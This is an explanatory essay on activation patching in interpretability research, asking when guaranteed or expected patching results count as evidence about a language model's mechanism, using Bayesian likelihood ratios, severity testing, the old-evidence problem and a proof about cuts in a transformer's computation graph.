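# When a Patching Result Is Evidence: Tautological and Expected Findings in Mechanistic Interpretability

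## What activation patching does and what the criticism says

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of machine learning research that tries to explain what a trained neural network does by finding the internal parts that do it. Researchers mostly study language models, the networks behind chatbots, which predict what comes next in a text. These networks develop their procedures through training rather than from rules written by a programmer. Training adjusts millions or billions of numerical weights until the predictions are good, and researchers can't simply read the resulting procedure from the weights.

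Activation patching is the main experiment in mechanistic interpretability. A researcher runs the network on two slightly different prompts, copies some internal values from one run into the other, and checks whether the answer changes. If it does, the researcher concludes that the copied values carried something the answer depends on. Researchers also call the technique interchange intervention, causal tracing, resample ablation, or causal mediation analysis, though they differ slightly on what each term covers.

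A common objection is that many of these experiments could hardly have had a different result. Copying in the changed word amounts to changing the prompt, and everyone already knew how the model would respond to the changed prompt. Judging this objection requires some knowledge of how a language model works internally.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Text enters a language model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model replaces each token with a vector, its embedding. Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each token position has a running vector called the residual stream. It starts as the token's embedding, and every layer adds its output to it.

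Each layer contains attention heads and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs). An attention head takes a weighted mix of information from other positions and adds it to the residual stream at its own position. An MLP works on one position at a time. Attention in these models runs only backwards, so nothing at a given position can depend on later tokens. After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream at the final position into a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, then turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

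An activation is a vector that the model computes at a particular layer, position and component, such as the output of one attention head or the residual stream after a given layer. Patching the residual stream is less specific than patching one head's output, because the residual stream is the sum of everything written to it so far. The tutorial *Activation Patching the Residual Stream* (2025) points out that such a patch can show that decisive information is present at a site, but not which head or MLP put it there.

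### A patching experiment, step by step

Given the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a competent model continues with "Mary". Changing the second "John" to "Mary" changes the continuation to "John". Researchers call this task indirect object identification. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) credit it to Wang et al. (2022), who described a circuit for it in the small language model GPT-2.

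The original sentence is the clean prompt, and the altered one, which differs in one token, is the corrupted prompt.

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save its activations.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and record the output.
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but at one chosen place overwrite the activation with the saved clean one. Everything that depends on that place now gets the clean value, and the rest of the model runs as usual.
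4. Measure how far the output has moved from the corrupted answer towards the clean one.

*PatchLens* (2026), which explains the method to non-experts, describes the same three runs with the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". It notes that in practice researchers sweep over many layers, positions and prompt pairs. A sweep produces a map of where a patch has an effect.

Clean values can be copied into a corrupted run, as above, or corrupted values into a clean one. Heimersheim and Nanda call the first denoising and the second noising, and stress that the two are not symmetric. Denoising tests whether the patched activation is enough to restore the clean answer, while noising tests whether the model can still give the clean answer without it. Suppose a component C gives the right output only when A and B both supply clean values. Copying clean A into the corrupted run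 does not restore the answer, because B is still corrupted, but copying corrupted A into the clean run breaks it. If a clean value from either A or B is enough for C, copying clean A restores the answer and copying corrupted A does not break it. A researcher who patches one component at a time in one direction can therefore miss important components.

The usual measure is the logit difference, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Subtracting cancels whatever raises both names alike, such as the machinery that has worked out that a name should come next. Logit differences also translate into odds: a difference of 3 makes "Mary" about twenty times as probable as "John". To compare patches across prompts, researchers rescale the measure into recovery, the share of the gap between the two unpatched runs that the patch closes:

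recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Each term is the logit difference in the run of that name. If the clean run gives +3, the corrupted run gives −3, and a patch brings the corrupted run up to +1.5, recovery is (1.5 + 3) / (3 + 3) = 0.75. A patch with no effect scores 0, and full restoration scores 1. The same scale works for other measures. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026), a study of how models assemble words from several tokens, applies it to the similarity between internal vectors.

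If a patch breaks the model so that it has no preference between the two names, the logit difference falls to 0 and recovery is (0 + 3) / 6 = 0.5, which looks like half a success. Heimersheim and Nanda warn about this kind of false positive and advise checking the logits of the two answers separately. It arises here because the prompts are symmetric. If the corrupted prompt had used a third name ("Alice gave a drink to"), Mary and John would be about equally good answers, the corrupted logit difference would be near 0, and breaking the model would give a recovery near 0.

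The choice of corrupted prompt also determines what the experiment can find. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, a positive result concerns only the difference between the two prompts. Replacing "John" with "Mary" in the second clause picks out activations that depend on which name is the indirect object. Components that identify the text as English, or that predict a name should come next, work the same way in both runs, so patching them will show no effect, however much the model relies on them.

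### The criticism as an argument

In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda (2023) takes an optimistic view of successful patches. If one activation is enough to change the model's whole output, he writes, "that's pretty strong evidence it matters". Critics dispute how strong this evidence is. Their criticism has no standard statement, and parts of it appear in reviews, methods papers and philosophy. Its strongest form has three premises.

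1. A result that would come out the same whatever the mechanism supports no account of the mechanism.
2. Patching in the representation of the changed token only re-creates the changed prompt, so its result would come out the same whatever the mechanism.
3. Running the changed prompt shows only that the answer depends on that token, which the researcher already knew.

So the patch proves little.

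Interpretability researchers themselves hold something close to premise 1. According to *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), a patch used to locate a concept should work if and only if the patched part faithfully represents that concept in the model's own computation. A patch that would work regardless of what the part represents fails the "only if" condition.

Premise 2 is easiest to see at the bottom of the network. Suppose we run the corrupted prompt but overwrite the embedding of the second "Mary" with the embedding of "John" from the clean run. Every vector entering the first layer is then the same as in the clean run. The weights are also the same, so every later activation must match and recovery is exactly 1. This is true whether the model compares the names or has memorised a table of sentences. It is even true of an untrained network with random weights, as long as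 its two unpatched runs differ.

*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) claims, however, that a patch can be effective only if the activation has a systematic structure, such that replacing it changes the model's behaviour instead of making its performance collapse. If that were true of every patch, success would always reveal something about how the model organises its information. The embedding patch is a counterexample, since it succeeds with no structure beyond a fixed vector for each word. The claim is more plausible for patches deeper in the network, where the copied vector has to work alongside others computed from a different prompt.

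How far premise 2 reaches therefore depends on what "the representation of the changed token" means. Some layers up, the residual stream at that token's position still carries information about the name, but later positions have already copied information about it from lower layers. Overwriting one vector does not correct those copies, so whether the answer flips depends on where this particular network keeps the information at that depth. Two networks with identical behaviour could differ in this. The output of a single attention head at the last position is even further from the embedding, and it depends on the changed token without representing it in any ordinary sense. So a critic who proves the premise for the embedding has not proved it for the head, and a defender cannot answer a complaint about embedding patches by pointing to head patches.

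Some experiments include a check on premise 2. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) examines attention heads that seem to carry a rule the model has picked up from examples in its prompt. In one control experiment, the donor prompt follows the same rule but uses a separate random set of tokens. If patching from that donor still helps, the effect cannot come from copying the words in question, because the donor does not contain them.

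Premise 3 rests on more than the remark that anyone could have typed the other prompt. Experimenters pick a pair of prompts because the model's answers to them differ. If they didn't, the denominator of the recovery formula would be zero and there would be nothing to measure. Dependence on the changed token is therefore a condition for starting the experiment, and it would be odd to report it as a finding. Dependence also reveals little about the inside of the model. Millière and Buckner (2024) argue in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II* that benchmarks, the standardised tests of model ability, are insufficient evidence about a model's mechanism because they only record which inputs go with which outputs. A patch that only reproduces a change of prompt has the same weakness, even if it is applied deep inside the network.

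### Guaranteed, expected, unexplanatory

People who call a patching result tautological may mean that logic guaranteed it, that everyone expected it, or that it is true but explains nothing. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) describes a similar ambiguity in "mechanism", "feature" and "circuit". Researchers use these words for different things, and their evidence can address a different question from the one their claim implies.

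Whether a result is logically guaranteed depends only on the experiment's set-up, so researchers can check before running anything by tracing which activations feed into which. A guaranteed result can still surprise people. For example, a researcher might patch a large group of activations without noticing that together they block every route from the changed token to the output, and then be delighted by a recovery of 1. The set-up guaranteed that recovery, so it is not evidence about the model, though it does confirm that the patching code works.

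Whether a result is expected, by contrast, depends on the observer. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, a public review of experiments in which the AI company Anthropic swapped concepts inside a language model, contains the remark "Obviously patching the final answer will eventually work". Close to the output, a model that is about to produce "Paris" must somehow represent "Paris", so swapping in another city there should change the answer. This prediction is sound but not guaranteed, because a swap can miss part of the representation or disturb something else. The reviewer was much more impressed by swaps of intermediate variables, which the model computes on the way to its answer and which appear in neither the prompt nor the output.

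A result can also be expected only because a hypothesis predicts it. The Stanford blog post *Methodological disaster zone* (2026) gives an arithmetic example. A model answers "2 * (3 + 5) =" with 16 and "3 * (2 + 1) =" with 9. A researcher suspects that a certain activation stores the sum in the brackets, and copies that activation from the second run into the first. If so, the model should now compute 2 × 3 and answer 6. Neither prompt has that answer, so the patch cannot have succeeded by turning one prompt into the other. The post counts a success as "a bit of evidence", and as stronger evidence if the prediction holds for all relevant inputs. It also concedes that such experiments need neatly matched pairs of prompts, and that choosing them may "stack the deck" in favour of the hypothesis.

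The criticism that a result explains nothing can be correct even when the result was neither guaranteed nor expected. In the philosophy of science that Millière and Buckner draw on, a mechanistic explanation identifies the parts of a system, their causal interactions and the organisation through which they produce the phenomenon. A descriptive model only redescribes the phenomenon. They call it the "Re-description Fallacy" to try to settle questions about a language model's mechanisms by observing that it only predicts the next token, or only multiplies matrices. Those descriptions are correct, but they don't answer the causal question.

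A patching study can make a similar mistake in its wording. "The answer depends on the second name, and changing that name changes the answer" is true of the running example, but it restates the task. Finding the layer where a patch takes effect adds a location to that restatement. Even a well-tested internal computation may be only part of the explanation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) observes, in a review of the field's limits, that it is hard to tell whether such a computation suffices for the behaviour or is one of several that produce it together. Copying the embedding of the second name would flip the answer both in a model that detects which name occurs twice and suppresses it, and in a model that has memorised a separate response for every arrangement of two names.

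## When a tautological or expected result counts as evidence

Premise 1 of the criticism is correct. If a result would be the same whatever the mechanism was, it is equally probable under every account of the mechanism, so by probability theory it supports none of them. But the premise covers only such results. A highly predictable result can still be more probable under one account than under another, and it then favors the first.

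### Bayes' rule in odds form

Let H be a hypothesis about a network, for instance that a certain attention head carries the name of the indirect object, and let E be the result of an experiment. The odds of H are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 0.5 means odds of 1, and a probability of 0.8 means odds of 4. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence, then takes a simple form:

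odds of H after seeing E = odds of H before seeing E × likelihood ratio

likelihood ratio = P(E | H) / P(E | not-H)

Statisticians call P(E | H), the probability of E if H is true, the likelihood of H. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* describes this term as unfortunate but now unavoidable, since in ordinary English it suggests the probability of H itself. Howson (2017) points out in *Putting on the Garber Style?* that E confirms H if and only if the likelihood ratio is above 1, provided H had some chance to begin with. A ratio below 1 counts against H, and a ratio of exactly 1 leaves the odds unchanged. Van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers (2022), in *A Bayesian perspective on severity*, reproduce a conventional scale on which a ratio between 1 and 3 is "anecdotal" evidence, 3 to 10 is moderate, 10 to 30 is strong and anything over 100 is extreme.

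Under these definitions, calling a result "obvious" can mean different things. A tautological result has probability 1 under every hypothesis, so its likelihood ratio is 1. An expected result has a high average probability across the hypotheses, weighted by how plausible each one is. A discriminating result has a likelihood ratio far from 1. Premise 1 covers tautological results and any others that are equally probable under both hypotheses. For example, a result with probability 0.7 under each also has a likelihood ratio of 1.

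Whether a result is expected, by contrast, depends on what the observer believed beforehand. Suppose a patch would succeed with probability 0.9 if a hypothesis H is true and 0.05 if it is false. An enthusiast who gives H a probability of 0.95 expects success with probability 0.86, while a sceptic who gives H a probability of 0.05 expects it with probability 0.09. If the patch succeeds, both should multiply their odds on H by 18, which moves the enthusiast from 0.95 to 0.997 and the sceptic from 0.05 to 0.49. The enthusiast may be right to call the result unsurprising, but that is because they already believed H, and the result is equally strong evidence for both observers.

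A result can also be surprising without being informative. A recovery of exactly 0.7312 is very improbable under any account of the network, but if it is equally improbable under all of them, it is not evidence for one over another.

### What an expected success is worth

Suppose a researcher gives H a probability of 0.5 and plans an experiment that will succeed with probability 0.99 if H is true and 0.90 if H is false. The overall probability of success is 0.945, so success is expected. Success would raise the probability of H to (0.5 × 0.99) / 0.945, or about 0.52, and failure would lower it to (0.5 × 0.01) / 0.055, or about 0.09. The table compares this experiment with the more discriminating one above, again starting from 0.5.

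| | 0.99 if true, 0.90 if false | 0.90 if true, 0.05 if false |
|---|---|---|
| Overall probability of success | 0.945 | 0.475 |
| Likelihood ratio of a success | 1.1 | 18 |
| Probability of H after a success | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Likelihood ratio of a failure | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Probability of H after a failure | 0.09 | 0.10 |

A failure in either experiment would count almost equally against H. The experiments differ in how often they will fail and in how much a success supports H.

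In both columns, weighting the two possible outcomes by their probabilities gives back the starting point. For the first experiment, 0.945 × 0.524 + 0.055 × 0.091 = 0.5. This holds in general, as Yudkowsky, in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, shows in a few lines. The probability of H is the probability that H and E are both true plus the probability that H is true and E is not, and each part can be rewritten:

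P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not-E) × P(not-E)

The right-hand side is the average of the beliefs the researcher might end up with, and it must equal their current belief. If an experiment is likely to raise their confidence slightly, it must also have a small chance of lowering it a lot. Nobody can design an experiment that will, on average, raise their confidence in a hypothesis. LessWrong's *Conservation of Expected Evidence* gives the principle's older names, the law of total expectation and the law of iterated expectations.

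Yudkowsky's illustration comes from Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of women condemned as witches and published an attack on the trials in 1631. A bad life was taken as proof of the accused woman's guilt, and so was a good one, since witches were said to dissemble. Fear in prison was a sign of guilt and so was calm. Someone at a single trial heard only one of these arguments and might have found it reasonable, but Spee had seen many trials and knew both. A patching study has the same problem if the researchers would have read a strong effect as proof that a head matters and a weak effect as proof that the network has a backup for it. One of those readings may be right, but they can't both raise the probability that the head matters.

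Small gains in evidence add up. Arbital's *Bayes' rule* recommends judging strength of evidence on a logarithmic scale, where the multiplication in Bayes' rule becomes addition. On that scale, it takes about thirty successes with a likelihood ratio of 1.1 to match one with a ratio of 18. The thirty must also be independent, meaning that if H is false, one success does not make the next more probable. Thirty prompts built from the same template with different names will rarely meet that condition.

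An experiment that confirms an expectation can still be worth running and publishing. Van Dongen and colleagues grade an experiment in advance by its expected evidential value, which is the average absolute value of the log likelihood ratio across possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. With natural logarithms, the first experiment in the table scores 0.22, the second scores 2.55, and a guaranteed result scores 0. More than half of the first experiment's score comes from the 5.5% chance that it fails. So the main reason to run such an experiment is to find out whether the expectation is true, and if a journal published only the failures, its readers couldn't tell a tested expectation from an untested one. Part of the argument over a 2026 paper from Anthropic is about whether its results were already known, which is a different complaint from saying that they could not have failed.

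### Eddington's net

Eddington's *The Philosophy of Physical Science* (1939) gives the best-known example of a result determined by the method. An ichthyologist casts a net into the sea and concludes from the catch that no sea creature is less than two inches long and that all sea creatures have gills. Both generalisations are true of this catch and will probably hold for the next one.

The net has a two-inch mesh, so the catch will contain no small creatures whether the sea has none or is full of them. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and hauling up the net a thousand times would not change it. In the book review *Sir Arthur Eddington's The philosophy of physical science*, Broad observes that someone who had noticed the mesh could have deduced the result without fishing, and would also have seen that the law should have been about the fish "that I can catch".

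In Eddington's analogy, the catch stands for physical science and the net for the sensory and intellectual equipment people use to obtain it. He held that some of the laws and constants of physics owe their form to that equipment. An obvious reply is that the mesh guarantees only a minimum size for the fish in the catch. If a two-inch net brought up nothing under five inches, that would be information about the sea.

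The catch can still be evidence for the second generalisation, that all sea creatures have gills. Suppose the alternative is that one in ten lacks gills, and the net catches creatures at random. A catch of twenty would then all have gills about 12% of the time, so an all-gilled catch favours the generalisation by a ratio of about 8. Now suppose that creatures without gills tend to be small. Many of them slip through the mesh, so an all-gilled catch becomes more probable even if the generalisation is false, and the ratio falls towards 1. How far it falls depends on facts about the sea that the ichthyologist may not know.

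The setup of a patching experiment guarantees some of its results. The choice of prompt pairs guarantees that the answer depends on the changed word, and copying the embedding guarantees a recovery of 1. The method biases other results without determining them, and for those a critic has to show that the bias is large, not just that it exists.

### Severe tests

The philosopher Deborah Mayo gives a stricter account of evidence in *Severe Testing* (2026). She holds that data support a hypothesis H only if they agree with H and there is a high probability that H would not have passed the test so well if it were false. She calls this probability the severity of the test.

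For an experiment that either succeeds or fails, severity is the probability of failure if H is false. It is 0 for the embedding patch, 0.10 for the first experiment in the table and 0.95 for the second. In these cases severity ranks the experiments as the likelihood ratio does, so premise 1 does not depend on choosing a side in the philosophy of statistics. *Statistical Science and Philosophy of Science* (2014), an earlier paper by Mayo, presents the gist of the requirement as one that Bayesians and frequentists presumably both accept. It adds that sincerely trying to find flaws is not enough.

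The two approaches disagree when researchers choose their hypotheses after looking at the data. Mayo cites the statistician George Barnard's remark that any hypothesis has a rival on which things had to turn out as they did. That rival fits the data perfectly but has passed no test. A sweep over many heads can produce a milder version of the problem. Suppose a hundred heads are all irrelevant, and each has a 5% chance of crossing some threshold through noise. The chance that at least one crosses it is 99.4%. A researcher who reports the head that crossed has used a method that was nearly certain to find something, and on Mayo's view this weakens the evidence even if the likelihood ratio for that head is 18.

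A Bayesian can answer that the prior should account for the search. If the researcher expected one head in a hundred to matter, the odds for any given head start at 1 to 99. A likelihood ratio of 18 raises them to 18 to 99, a probability of only about 15%. Howson similarly suggests that a hypothesis invented to fit a result should start with a lower prior probability than a serious one. This works in principle, but a published study may report the ratio without saying how many heads the researchers tried, and readers then can't do the calculation. Mayo recommends only that those who report such ratios also report severity.

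Her other objection concerns the choice of rival hypothesis. Suppose the hypothesis is that 90% of swans are white, and the only alternative is that all swans are black. A single white swan refutes the alternative, so the ratio in favour of 90% is infinite, even though nobody has tested 90% against 30% or 60%. Mayo calls this the fallacy of non-exhaustive contrastivism, and it can occur in patching studies. Suppose a patch on some head restores the answer with probability 0.9 if the head carries the name, 0.01 if the head does nothing, and 0.8 if the head carries something else that happens to differ between the two prompts, such as which of two positions holds the repeated word. The ratio for a success is 90 if the only alternative is that the head does nothing, but 0.9 / 0.405, or about 2.2, if both alternatives are included and weighted equally. Bayes' rule requires the second calculation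 because the denominator of its ratio uses not-H, which covers every alternative. Mayo therefore directs her objection at tests that compare two chosen hypotheses, not at Bayesian inference in general.

Van Dongen and colleagues reply that severity matters but belongs in the design of the experiment. They concede that once the data are in, the likelihood ratio is the same however severe the test was, but they argue that a Bayesian can choose hypotheses that make risky predictions. They borrow an example from the psychologist Paul Meehl about predicting next month's rain in Turin. A theory that it will rain on three days fits 4,060 of the roughly one billion possible patterns of wet and dry days, while a theory that names the three days fits only one. In a hypothetical clinical trial, they compare a hypothesis that puts two treatments' success rates at 20–30% and 70–80% with a vaguer one that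 puts them below and above half. When the data match both, the likelihood ratio for the specific hypothesis is 4.4 with four patients per treatment, higher than the 3.9 for the vague one with twenty.

The arithmetic experiment described earlier is a useful test because its prediction is specific: the transplanted sum should make the model answer 6. Almost any disturbance would change the output, but few wrong hypotheses would lead to the correct prediction that it changes to 6.

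Van Dongen and colleagues also argue that Mayo's severity measure ignores context. In her example, a leak in a water plant's cooling system discharges water that should average 150 degrees Fahrenheit, and 153 would be an emergency. Measurements average 152, with a standard error of 1. The claim that the true temperature exceeds 153 passes with a severity of only 0.16, so the data do not support it. Van Dongen and colleagues object that the severity would still be 0.16 if the normal temperature were 100, when a reading of 152 ought to alarm everyone. The objection has force if the water can only be at its normal temperature or at the dangerous one. If it can be at any temperature, 152 is still poor evidence for "above 153", even if it is a good reason to shut down the plant. The disagreement is therefore largely about which alternatives should be considered. No formula settles that for a patching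 experiment either, so somebody has to list the other ways the patch could have worked.

### Evidence that everyone already had

Premise 3 of the criticism includes the complaint that the researcher already knew the answer depended on the changed word. This raises the question of whether it matters when a fact became known. The philosopher Clark Glymour raised a puzzle about this, which Garber quotes at length in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory*. Scientists often argue for new theories from old facts. In 1915 Einstein supported general relativity by showing that it explained an anomaly in Mercury's orbit, the slow advance of its closest point to the sun, which astronomers had established more than half a century before. But if everyone is certain of a fact, its probability is 1, and so is its probability given the theory. Bayes' rule then multiplies the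 theory's probability by 1/1, leaving it unchanged. Old evidence therefore seems unable to confirm any theory, a conclusion Glymour regarded as absurd.

Garber divides the puzzle into two questions. The first is why we still call the orbit of Mercury good evidence today, when citing it no longer changes anyone's mind. He answers that a fact supports a theory if learning it would have raised our confidence in the theory, had we not already known it, though it is hard to work out what else we would have believed in that case. The second is why Einstein's own confidence rose in 1915, when he had learned nothing new about Mercury. According to Garber, Einstein had learned a logical relation, that his equations entailed the known orbit.

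Howson rejects this second answer. If Garber is right, a truth of pure mathematics confirmed a theory of gravity, which Howson finds bizarre, and practically every physicist has been wrong to say that Mercury's orbit confirmed it. Discovering that relativity entails the orbit may have raised Einstein's confidence, but a drug might have done that too without being evidence for the theory. On Howson's account, the orbit confirms relativity because relativity made it highly probable and the only rival theory made it extremely improbable. These relations between theories and data still hold after somebody learns the data. Mayo (2017), in *The Conversion of Subjective Bayesian, Colin Howson*, stresses that relativity predicted the orbit "without adjustments", although astronomers had long recognised the anomaly as a difficulty for Newton's theory.

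Howson's view seems better as an account of what the evidence supports, and Garber's as an account of what Einstein learned. On either view, a fact can still be evidence if we already knew it. Suppose everyone knows that a model makes mistakes on sentences in which one name occurs three times. If somebody proposes a circuit for other reasons and then notices that it would make mistakes on exactly those sentences, the known fact supports the circuit. The fact that the model's answer depends on the changed word doesn't support the circuit, because every mechanism that reproduces the model's answers predicts it equally well.

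Garber adds that if a scientist constructs a hypothesis specifically to account for a fact, knowing from the start that it will, then its success in doing so should add no further support. The fact has already made the hypothesis seem worth considering. Similarly, a researcher who builds a circuit from the heads that scored highest in a sweep cannot then cite those scores as confirmation of the circuit. Results from new prompts or a different kind of intervention could provide confirmation.

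### Learning from a guaranteed result

Bayesian theory in its usual form requires a rational person to be certain of every logical and mathematical truth. Garber thinks this is unreasonable, because not knowing the smallest prime above a million should be no more irrational than not knowing how many volumes the Library of Congress holds. People who have not worked out a consequence can still learn it, sometimes by running the experiment. Broad reports that Eddington admitted physicists had discovered most of the laws he had in mind through complicated experiments, even if someone could have deduced them.

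The researcher who patches a large group of activations may again not notice that the patch blocks every route from the changed token to the output. If she thinks full recovery has only an even chance when H is false, she might double her odds on H after seeing it. When she later traces the connections, she finds that recovery had a probability of 1 whether or not H was true. She has learned something about her experiment, but she has to undo the change to her odds on H. Her first calculation was reasonable given what she had worked out at the time, but the result is not evidence for H to a reader who has already traced the routes.

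The same result may still be good evidence about other hypotheses, such as whether the patching code is correct. If it is, copying the embedding must give a recovery of 1. If the code has a bug, such as copying from the wrong position, the recovery might be 1 only three times in ten. A recovery of 1 then favours correct code by a likelihood ratio of about 3.3, and any other value proves that something is wrong with the code. Whether a result is tautological depends on the question, so a critic who calls it tautological needs to say which hypotheses it fails to separate.

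### Hindsight and recorded predictions

All of these calculations need the probability of the result if H is false, and people usually estimate it after they know the result. This can bias the estimate upward, because someone who has just read that a patch succeeded can easily think of reasons why it had to. They may say it had a 0.9 probability of succeeding even if H were false, when the day before they might have said 0.05. That change is enough to turn strong evidence for H into almost no evidence.

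Hindsight can also mislead the researchers who ran a study into believing that their hypothesis clearly predicted the result, when it would have accommodated several others. Yudkowsky uses the example of Spee's witches to explain why scientists write down their predictions in advance, since an observer sees only one branch of the argument. For a patching study, it is useful to record how probable the predicted result is if H is true and if H is false, and which outcome would count as a failure. Some circuit researchers now set such thresholds before they run their tests. Critics could do the same, and one who wrote down "this will succeed, and it would succeed under any of these four mechanisms" before the experiment would have a much better case than one who said so afterwards.

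Some people disagree about what recording a prediction adds. On Mayo's view, fixing the hypothesis beforehand changes the evidence, because the researcher can no longer pick whichever hypothesis best fits the data. A Bayesian who holds that the likelihood ratio contains all the evidence considers the date of the prediction irrelevant, and uses the record only to check whether people are stating their probabilities honestly. Both views give a reason to keep the record, but on either view it can't make a guaranteed result into evidence. Copying the embedding gives a recovery of 1 in every network whose two unpatched runs differ, so a researcher who predicts this in writing will always be right.

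## Which patches succeed whatever the mechanism

According to premise 2 of the criticism, patching in the representation of the changed token only re-creates the changed prompt. This is true of only some patches. A short argument about graphs shows which patches must succeed and which might fail, without requiring any knowledge of the weights.

### The cut argument

A network's computation can be drawn as a directed graph. Each activation is a node, and an arrow runs from one node to another if the network uses the first to compute the second. The graph starts at the prompt's tokens and ends at the logits for the next token. It has no loops because the network computes its activations in a fixed order. If the clean and corrupted prompts have the same length, both runs have the same graph and compute each activation with the same function, so they differ only because some tokens differ.

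A cut is a set of activations that every path from a changed token to the output passes through. If a researcher copies the clean values of a whole cut into the corrupted run, the output will exactly match the clean run's.

To prove this, we call a node exposed if some path from a changed token reaches it without touching a patched node, so patched nodes are never exposed. We then go through the unexposed nodes in the order the network computes them and check that each has its clean value in the patched run.

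1. A patched node has its clean value because the researcher put it there.
2. An unchanged token is the same in both prompts.
3. Any other unexposed node takes its inputs from earlier nodes, and none of these can be exposed. If one were, the path to it could continue along one more arrow and expose this node too. So all the inputs already have their clean values, and the same function applied to the same inputs gives the same result as in the clean run.

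By the definition of a cut, the output is unexposed, so it has its clean value.

The proof doesn't depend on the weights, so it applies to a trained model, to a model with random weights (one reason to use untrained networks as controls), and to any mechanism either might contain. Recovery is 1 in every case, so the likelihood ratio for any hypothesis about the mechanism is 1. The proof also works with the two prompts exchanged, so copying the corrupted values of a cut into the clean run must give the corrupted output. Denoising and noising therefore always agree at a cut, although they can disagree elsewhere.

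A patch is also certain to fail, with a recovery of 0, in two cases. If no path leads from any changed token to the patched activation, that activation is identical in both runs, so the patch replaces it with the same value. If no path leads from the patched activation to the output, the patch can't affect the answer.

When the patched activations do not form a cut, the corrupted word can still influence the output through at least one unpatched path. The size of that influence depends on the weights.

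### Cuts in a transformer

Information in a transformer either moves up the residual stream at one position or passes through an attention head to a later position, so the cuts are fairly easy to find.

If the prompts differ in only one token, that token's embedding is a cut. But names and phrases often span several tokens. The tutorial *Activation Patching the Residual Stream* replaces "Taylor Swift" with "Albert Einstein", and each name is two tokens long. Patching one position at the bottom of the network would leave the model with something like "Taylor Einstein", so no single-position patch there is guaranteed to restore the answer.

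The residual stream at one layer is a cut if the patch covers all positions, because the model computes everything after that layer from it. *Causal Graphs of GPT-2-Small’s Residual Stream* describes the stream at each layer as a bottleneck that all prior information passes through. Patching positions before the changed token has no effect, so the patch needs to cover only that token and the positions after it.

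After the last attention layer, the next-token prediction depends only on the residual stream at the final position, because neither the remaining MLP nor the conversion to logits uses information from other positions. Patching in the clean residual stream there therefore restores the clean prediction whatever the mechanism. This is guaranteed for only one token. If the model generates a second, its attention heads can attend to the position where the prompt was changed, which still holds the corrupted name.

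Other architectures have the same kind of cut. Mamba is a language model that carries information along the text in a running state instead of using attention. Its residual stream at the position where the model gives its answer becomes a cut only after the last block, because that block can still bring in information from other positions.

If the changed token is not the final token, information about it can reach the final position only through attention heads. The outputs of all attention heads at the final position, across all layers, therefore form a less obvious cut. Another is the residual stream at the changed position, patched at every layer at once, because everything that later positions read from there is then clean. When a researcher keeps adding heads to a patch until recovery reaches 1, the heads may be a circuit, or the patch may simply have become a cut.

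Patching the changed position at a single later layer is not guaranteed to succeed, because attention may already have copied the word elsewhere. The residual stream at a position may also drift away from that position's own token. *Residual Connections and the Causal Shift* (Lys, Gripon and colleagues, 2026) decoded the residual stream at each layer of Gemma-2-2B into the nearest words of the vocabulary. The decoded word usually matched the current token in early layers and the next token in late layers, with the change at around layer 17. This result is an average over ordinary text and does not show that later heads can no longer access the original word. A patching experiment has to establish that for each model and task.

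Khan, P and Shaik (2026), in *Deneb-Vritra*, ran a patching experiment on Laya, a model that chooses between options. Each option has a name and a description, and the model scores it at a marker token placed in front of it. The researchers moved the names onto the wrong descriptions, then restored the original activations at the markers, one layer at a time. Restoring them at any layer from 16 onwards undid the swap. The architecture did not guarantee this result. The model has 28 layers, numbered from 0, followed by two more that also mix information between positions, so information from the misplaced names could still have reached the markers after layer 16. The result therefore suggests that, in this model, little of it does.

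A single head or MLP is never a cut in an ordinary transformer, since each layer adds its output to the residual stream and the existing contents continue past it. Yet patching one component can restore the answer completely. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a small circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination by raising the logit of "Prize". If both words are corrupted, patching in that neuron's clean value is enough to restore the answer, because the clean run computed that value from the clean words and the head's clean output. They call such a set of components a cross-section of the circuit. The neuron blocks every path that this circuit uses, though not every path in the architecture. High recovery from a patch that is not a cut can therefore be informative, because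 it suggests that the open paths carried little that mattered for those prompts.

### A network small enough to work by hand

Take a network with three token positions and two layers, in which each residual stream is a single number. The first and last tokens have the embedding 1. The middle token is the one that changes, with an embedding x of +1 in the clean prompt and −1 in the corrupted one. Only the last position reads from the others. In layer 1 it adds the first stream once and the middle stream b times, and in layer 2 it adds the middle stream d times:

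last position after layer 1 = 1 + 1 + b·x

output = 2 + b·x + d·x

We treat the output as a logit difference. With b = 1 and d = 3, the clean output is 6 and the corrupted output is −2, a gap of 8. If we run the corrupted prompt and copy in the clean middle stream after layer 1, the last position already holds 2 − 1 = 1, computed from the corrupted token. It then adds 3 × 1 and ends at 4, so recovery is (4 + 2) / 8 = 0.75. If we copy in the last position's clean value instead, it starts from 3, adds 3 × (−1) and ends at 0, for a recovery of 0.25.

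A second network with b = 3 and d = 1 also outputs 6 and −2. It agrees with the first on every input because b + d is 4 in both. The only difference is that the second network reads most of the middle token early instead of late. The table also includes a third network with arbitrary weights, b = −0.7 and d = 0.2.

| Patched activations | Reads late (b = 1, d = 3) | Reads early (b = 3, d = 1) | Arbitrary (b = −0.7, d = 0.2) |
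|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding of the middle token | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Middle and last positions after layer 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Last position after layer 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Middle position after layer 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | −0.4 |
| Last position after layer 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.4 |
| First position, any layer | 0 | 0 | 0 |

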